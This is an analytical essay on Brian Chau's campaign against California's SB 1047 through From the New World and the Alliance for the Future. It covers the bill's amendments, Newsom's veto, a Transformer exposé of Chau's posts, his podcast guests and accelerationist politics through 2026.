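In June 2024 Chau argued against SB 1047 on From the New World, first in a sentence, then in a paragraph, then in an essay. He also wrote against the bill for the libertarian magazine Reason. He predicted that it would entrench large companies, single out open source, and hand control to unelected "decels", e/acc slang for people who want to slow technology down. He preferred a bipartisan US Senate plan that prioritized funding AI research.

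The bill's June text created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let it charge developers fees. Chau wrote that its officials could "direct criminal liability and change regulatory standards at will". He was partly right about the standards, because developers had to follow the Division's guidance and the Division could add criteria for their safety protocols. But it had no power over criminal liability. It could advise the state's attorney general, who would have to bring a civil case. The Alliance went further in its appeal to supporters, claiming that the Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers for "thoughtcrime", though the bill gave it no such powers.

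Chau's claim about prison had a narrow basis in the perjury clause. He cited a state estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on extra incarceration, and warned that the bill would lock up developers "who fail to predict how their AI models will be used". But perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a wrong prediction made in good faith does not qualify. Wiener (2024) had already explained this on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. The June text also protected a developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith, if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

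Still, executives had reason to be nervous, because to get the exemption they had to certify a model's safety before the model existed. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer could not test a model without training it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the arrangement was confusing and proposed removing the exemption.

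Chau's argument about startups relied on a definition that the legislature removed on 5 June. The May text also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so a startup that found a cheaper method could have fallen under the law. Chau added that computing gets cheaper every year, which would bring smaller firms over the threshold. The June amendment dropped the performance test and added the $100 million minimum cost. Falling prices then helped startups, because training runs that became cheap enough were no longer covered. Chau's prediction that the rules would reach more companies each year also assumed that training runs would keep growing rapidly, which he had argued against in 2023.

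*Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, makes a better version of the objection. Its signatories point out that the cost of a training run is hard to define and that the Division would have a motive to inspect companies' accounts. They also note that a competitor training an equivalent model six months later, at lower prices, might escape the rules. They object to arbitrary treatment, which the June amendment made worse while protecting small firms.

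Chau's strongest point concerned open source, though his example was poor. He imagined a developer being held liable because a criminal added a malware link to a harmless introductory email written by its model. Under the June text, the damage would have to be catastrophic and significantly harder to cause without the model, and an email like this would rarely meet the second condition. But developers did have to take reasonable steps to stop others from causing such harm with modified copies, which is very hard once the weights are public.

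The committee's own analysis supports him here. Its proposed amendments kept the original developer responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for original training. Yet OpenAI had reported that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of changes.

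Critics also feared that developers would have to build a remote "kill switch" into every downloaded copy. Wiener replied that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Brookings judges that the amended June wording left some doubt, which the final text removed by limiting the duty to models the developer controls.

### The August amendments

In August Wiener replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with a civil one and changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" to the more familiar "reasonable care". At the request of the AI company Anthropic, he also barred the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices until catastrophic harm had happened or was imminent. Developers would still need a yearly outside audit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

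Chau conceded in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", above all on criminal liability. He said it would now merely bankrupt individuals and small companies, but this claim ignored the $100 million threshold. He also complained that the sponsors were advertising the end of the Frontier Model Division when it was gone "in name only". The Board of Frontier Models, which the June amendments had set up to supervise the Division, remained and could still issue guidance and update the thresholds. Its job was narrower than the Division's had been, so both he and the sponsors were exaggerating.

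He was less fair about the timing. He argued that Wiener had held back these changes until August to win good publicity for a bill that served "Doomer billionaires" ("doomer" is a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe). But Wiener had amended the bill three times in April alone, and he told KQED that he made the August changes largely to improve its chances with lawmakers and the governor during a budget deficit, which is an ordinary reason for a late concession.

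### Transformer's investigation

While the Alliance was campaigning against SB 1047, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*. The article quoted posts in which Chau called the United States a "Black Supremacist country", described single women as "leftover" and implied that transgender people are mentally ill. In December 2023, when Harvard's president was Claudine Gay, a black woman, he had joked about a black female "affirmative action hire" running the university and needing a white man to feed her answers. In a January 2024 post on AI deepfakes, he called George Floyd, the black man whose murder by a police officer set off the protests of 2020, a "domestic abuser", which Transformer reported was false.

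Transformer also accused the Alliance of making false claims about SB 1047, including the "police powers" and "thoughtcrime" lines. It noted that Wiener had rejected Chau's statement that the bill was being "fast tracked". Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, and his August post on the bill did not mention the article.

Transformer's founder, Shakeel Hashim, had earlier run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he was not neutral about a group that opposed AI safety regulation. But the article quotes Chau's public posts, and the text of the bill confirms the charge about police powers. Chau's remarks do not make his other arguments about SB 1047 wrong, but they matter because he was a lobbyist who presented his group as speaking for ordinary users and treated Google's diversity efforts as evidence of political manipulation.

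### The veto and the Alliance's influence

The California Legislature passed the final bill on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California Senate press release.

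Newsom shared the manifesto's preference for rules that depend on how people use AI, but he worried that the bill covered too few models, while Chau thought it would reach too many developers. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, contrary to the Alliance's policy of punishing harm afterwards.

There is little evidence that the Alliance affected the veto. The Assembly committee did not list it among the bill's registered opponents in June, though Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* later did. Opponents with far more influence had joined by August, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Both appear in the supporters' account of their defeat, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Representative Zoe Lofgren set out her objections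 in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). In its own summary of the veto, Alliance for the Future credits bipartisan opposition from politicians and claims no part in the result.

The Alliance may have had more effect on the August amendments. Brookings concludes that misleading claims about the bill helped change its text, and it cites the "police powers" and "thoughtcrime" wording as the most hyperbolic version of the perjury claim. But the startup accelerator Y Combinator was spreading a milder version to a much larger audience, so Wiener would probably have dropped the criminal penalty without Chau's help.

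In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as the product of a yearlong rethink that began with the veto.

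## Guests, readers and allies, and the newsletter since late 2024

Chau kept interviewing people for most of his time as a lobbyist. His guest list shows who was in the newsletter's circle and how far its subject moved to AI.

### Who came on the podcast

Play Podcasts lists 118 episodes between April 2022 and June 2025. Sixteen are reposts, duplicates, compilations, solo recordings or Chau's appearance on another show, which leaves 102 new interviews.

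| Guests | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders and investors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| AI and technology policy specialists | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Economists | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| New Right writers and publishers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Others | 23 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| All new interviews | 33 | 26 | 28 | 15 |
| Interviews mainly about AI, by title | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The New Right is a loose network of American writers who reject both liberalism and the free-market conservatism that preceded Donald Trump. Many of them write for the Claremont Institute, a California think tank, or the magazine Compact. Some guests could be classified differently. Askonas counts as New Right here because he writes for Compact, but he also works on technology policy. Hanania, the most frequent guest with five interviews, is excluded from the group because he criticises the right as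 often as he speaks for it.

The podcast never became mainly about AI. The share of interviews on the subject rose from zero in 2022 to about 15% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, then fell to 27%. Even when AI was most common, between the Alliance's launch in March 2024 and the end of that November, it was the subject of only nine of the 22 interviews. In the same months Chau also talked about arguments for God, the evolution of envy and the fight over Trump's legacy.

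The count probably understates the change in the newsletter as a whole, because Chau released no episodes between 9 May and 5 August 2024 and spent part of that gap writing against SB 1047. The current list is also incomplete. It omits an interview with Roon, an anonymous machine learning engineer, that appears on Podchaser's *Cactus*, a page of guest credits. That page also credits Yarvin with four appearances.

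The kind of guest changed more clearly than the subject did. Economists gave seven of the interviews in 2022 and none in 2025. Three of the technology guests, Marc Andreessen, Martin Casado and Anjney Midha, were partners at a16z when Chau interviewed them. A fourth, the podcaster and investor Erik Torenberg, had become a general partner there by January 2026, according to Podfriend's *The Ben & Marc Show*. The policy guests of 2024 included Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation and Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that leans Democratic. Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, appeared twice. He joined the White House science office later in 2025 and helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

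Chau's earlier guests on AI had disagreed with one another more. Samuel Hammond, a policy economist who appeared twice in 2023, had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. In February 2024, Chau linked to that proposal and to an essay arguing that AI is easy to control in his notes to an interview with Roko Mijic, a writer from the rationalist community. After the Alliance's launch, none of Chau's guests on AI was a prominent advocate of safety regulation. He had once made a point of inviting people he disagreed with, but he seems to have stopped doing so on AI.

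### The Andreessen interview

Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, did more than any other guest to connect Chau with the accelerationists. His two-hour interview of 11 September 2023 was titled "The Time to Fight for AI is Now". In June he had published "Why AI Will Save the World", which argued that AI is a tool with no wish to kill anyone. He divided people calling for restrictions into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. The terms come from Prohibition, which both groups had reason to support. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* places that essay in a public career going back to his 2011 article "Why Software Is Eating the World".

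Chau's reading list for the episode suggests how the two men approached the fight. It includes *The True Believer*, Eric Hoffer's study of the psychology of mass movements, and *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* by the historian Elting Morison. Morison's best-known case is the US Navy's resistance to a far more accurate way of aiming guns, which threatened the habits and ranks of ships' officers. The argument that institutions resist useful inventions because insiders would lose by them is very close to "Rule of Midwits". A host and guest who start from that argument may discuss the critics' motives more than their evidence. But Chau also linked to an episode of Sam Harris's podcast in which Harris, who takes the danger seriously, debated Andreessen.

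Five weeks later Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed Verdon's online pseudonym among its "patron saints". By the following March, Verdon was on the Alliance's board. Chau therefore had access to the movement's most powerful sympathiser before the movement was widely known, and then to one of its founders. He linked to the Andreessen interview in the notes to both of his October 2023 episodes and reposted it in December 2024.

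### "Economists vs EAs"

Chau also linked the interview to his post "Economists vs EAs" (effective altruists), which grew out of a letter he wrote after a meeting between the two groups. In the letter, *A brief letter to EAs and economists*, he reduces economics to the principle that "equilibria respond to imbalance": when a new technology upsets a market, prices and people adjust. He reduces computer science to the principle that simple, self-improving software takes over its industry. Economists therefore expect the economy to absorb AI, while AI safety researchers ask what happens if the industry that software takes over is human labour. Chau says he has many friends on both sides and asks each side to try the other's logic.

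In "Economists vs EAs", Chau develops the economists' side. He uses Friedrich Hayek's work to answer a criticism of the letter, that neither slogan explains why societies are prosperous. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, who each know local facts that no planner could collect. Markets coordinate those people through prices, producing what he called an "extended order" that is more sophisticated than any single mind. Chau concludes that progress does not come from the ability to calculate. If so, a machine that calculates far better than any human would still depend on the order around it.

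This is a good argument against the fear that a single brilliant machine could work everything out alone and outmanoeuvre the world. It is weaker if millions of AI systems trade, hire and learn local facts within the market, because they would then benefit from the extended order too.

Adjustment can also be harsh. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million by 1960. The market for animal labour had responded to the tractor and the car as Chau's principle predicts. Economists reply that people can keep working even when machines do everything better, because computing power is scarce and its owners will use it where it earns most. That protects some jobs but does not guarantee a living wage.

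One reader of the letter raised a different doubt, suggesting that software might be "eating the world" only in the sense that writing once did, with people using it for nearly everything because it is cheap and useful. On that view, the spread of software need not lead to monopoly or catastrophe. Chau later made a similar argument in Washington.

### Where Chau differed from e/acc

The leading e/acc writers expect AI to become enormously powerful and welcome it. Verdon bases the movement on thermodynamics, treating the growth of intelligence as a continuation of the process that produced life, and does not particularly care whether intelligence stays biological. Chau opposed the same laws they did, but he thought AGI very unlikely within two decades and objected that the laws would burden a useful technology to prevent something he did not expect to happen.

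This scepticism did not exclude people from the group. Casado's September 2024 episode was titled "AI's Hard Limits and Open Problems", and its chapters covered whether AI would become a monopoly and whether information theory limits AI agents. An investor in startups has practical reasons to hope for such limits, because a few giants would own the industry if progress came only from ever-larger models.

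That November, Chau interviewed Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology. Ding made an argument missing from the Alliance's manifesto, that great powers have gained more by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy than by inventing them first. If he is right, AI could do much for American growth even if models stopped improving, so Chau could promise an economic cure while forecasting a technical slowdown. Chau titled the episode "How Can We Beat China? Build AI People Want" and linked to it twice more in January 2025.

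He also cared more than most accelerationists about who sets a model's values. In February 2023 he reposted his appearance on Moment of Zen, a technology podcast co-hosted by Torenberg, with chapters titled "Why pluralism instead of truthism?" and "How can pluralism win?" By pluralism he meant a variety of AI models with different outlooks, rather than one model that is supposed to have the right answers. That September he discussed the idea on The Jim Rutt Show (2023). The episode's notes also mention "nanny rails", a mocking term for the restrictions companies put on chatbots.

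### Readers and events

It is unclear how many people read the newsletter. The only dated audience figures come from the podcast app Castbox. Around March 2025, it showed 44 subscribers and 3,007 plays for 110 episodes. After the June episode, it showed 43 subscribers and 3,186 plays for 118. Even if all the new plays were of the eight added episodes, those episodes averaged about 22 plays each. These figures leave out Apple Podcasts, Spotify and Substack's own player, and nobody outside those companies knows what share of Chau's listeners used Castbox.

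His reach among other writers and hosts is easier to see. Besides the grant from Cowen, he had invitations from Rutt, Torenberg, Hanania and the geneticist Razib Khan, who all had their own audiences. Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, came on the podcast in January 2025. Chau's Twitter followers chose the Cowen interview when he asked for their favourite episode at the end of 2022, which he admitted was partly because of Cowen's fame.

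He also brought readers together in person. His episode notes of 1 October 2024, two days after Newsom's veto, advertised an "AI Meetup / SB 1047 is Over Party", and a week later he announced a From the New World dinner. The newsletter probably had a modest general audience and a better-connected one among technologists and policy writers, but there are no attendance figures to check this.

### DeepSeek, Vance and the return to political theory

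In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best released model. Chau wrote a post on R1 and its predecessor V3, then discussed them with Hanania on 29 January. DeepSeek helped his case for open-source models, since American limits on releasing weights would not have stopped a company in Hangzhou. But it was awkward for his technical forecast, because R1's gains came largely from the newer training for reasoning, a source of progress that his 2023 essay on hardware had left out.

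His notes to that episode also link to an essay by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In March he interviewed Midha for an episode titled "Pivot to Algorithms". Its notes included an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that DeepSeek's low costs fitted an existing trend and made controls on chip exports more important.

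Chau's other AI post of that winter urged readers to take JD Vance's AI speech literally. Vance, the new vice president, told a summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that American AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that people should be suspicious when large incumbents ask for safety rules. The Alliance had made all these arguments a year earlier, but so had many others. The speech is therefore evidence that Chau's side had won over the administration, though it doesn't show whether Chau himself had any influence.

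With allies in office, Chau gave more of the podcast to political theory. His guests between February and April 2025 included Jonathan Keeperman, who runs the New Right publisher Passage Press; Nathan Pinkoski, on "actually existing postliberalism"; and Geoff Shullenberger, on Michel Foucault in America. Chau also interviewed Kevin Dolan, who organised a conference on raising birth rates, but wrote a post called "Why I Am Not a Pronatalist".

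On 26 May he republished five hours of conversations with Yarvin, recorded in 2022 and 2023. "I took them down during my time in DC," he said, adding that listeners had often asked for them back. He did not say why he had removed them. The most likely reason is that, as a lobbyist seeking votes from both parties, he did not want legislators' staff to find hours of friendly talk with an opponent of democracy. He was less cautious about other guests. In May 2024, while running the Alliance, he interviewed Jeremy Carl of the Claremont Institute about a book alleging anti-white discrimination.

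### Leaving the Alliance

Alliance for the Future now lists Chau among its alumni as a former executive director but doesn't give the date he left. Khan still introduced him as executive director on 29 January 2025, and by late May Chau was writing about Washington in the past tense, so he probably left between those dates. Neither he nor the Alliance appears to have explained the departure publicly. The new administration's friendliness may have made the work less urgent, and the Alliance, a small group with no named backers, may have run short of money, but both explanations are guesses.

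The same biography calls him "the current author of the AI Pluralism newsletter" and does not mention From the New World. Rutt's notes linked to AI Pluralism in September 2023, before the Alliance existed. It may have been a section of the From the New World Substack. In April 2024 the podcast feed carried the first Ball interview twice, the second time with a note that Chau was "crossposting the From the New World episode", and he later mentioned a "main section" when republishing an interview. The biography is weak evidence that he still writes AI Pluralism, since the Alliance may have only added the word "former" to an old text.

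The last listed episode, from 16 June 2025, is "Reasoning Models and The Last Man", an interview with the pseudonymous programmer Lumpenspace. The title refers to both Nietzsche and the newest AI research, and the episode notes link to DeepSeek's paper on R1. Eleven months later, Play Podcasts still listed nothing newer, and Deezer's list ends with the same episode. These directories track only audio, so Chau may have kept publishing written posts.

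### Accelerationism in 2026

Better-funded organisations have carried on e/acc's policy programme, though it is hard to measure how many people still call themselves e/acc. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. The next month a16z and Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

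Accelerationists were still using the arguments of 2024 two years later. In July 2026, a16z released podcast episodes called "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet" and "The Fight Over Open Source AI" on consecutive days. A week later, it released an interview with Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called "Did We Already Reach AGI?" In 2023, Chau could oppose regulation by arguing that such a question was decades away. Accelerationists in 2026 have to make the harder case that very capable AI is safe enough without new rules.
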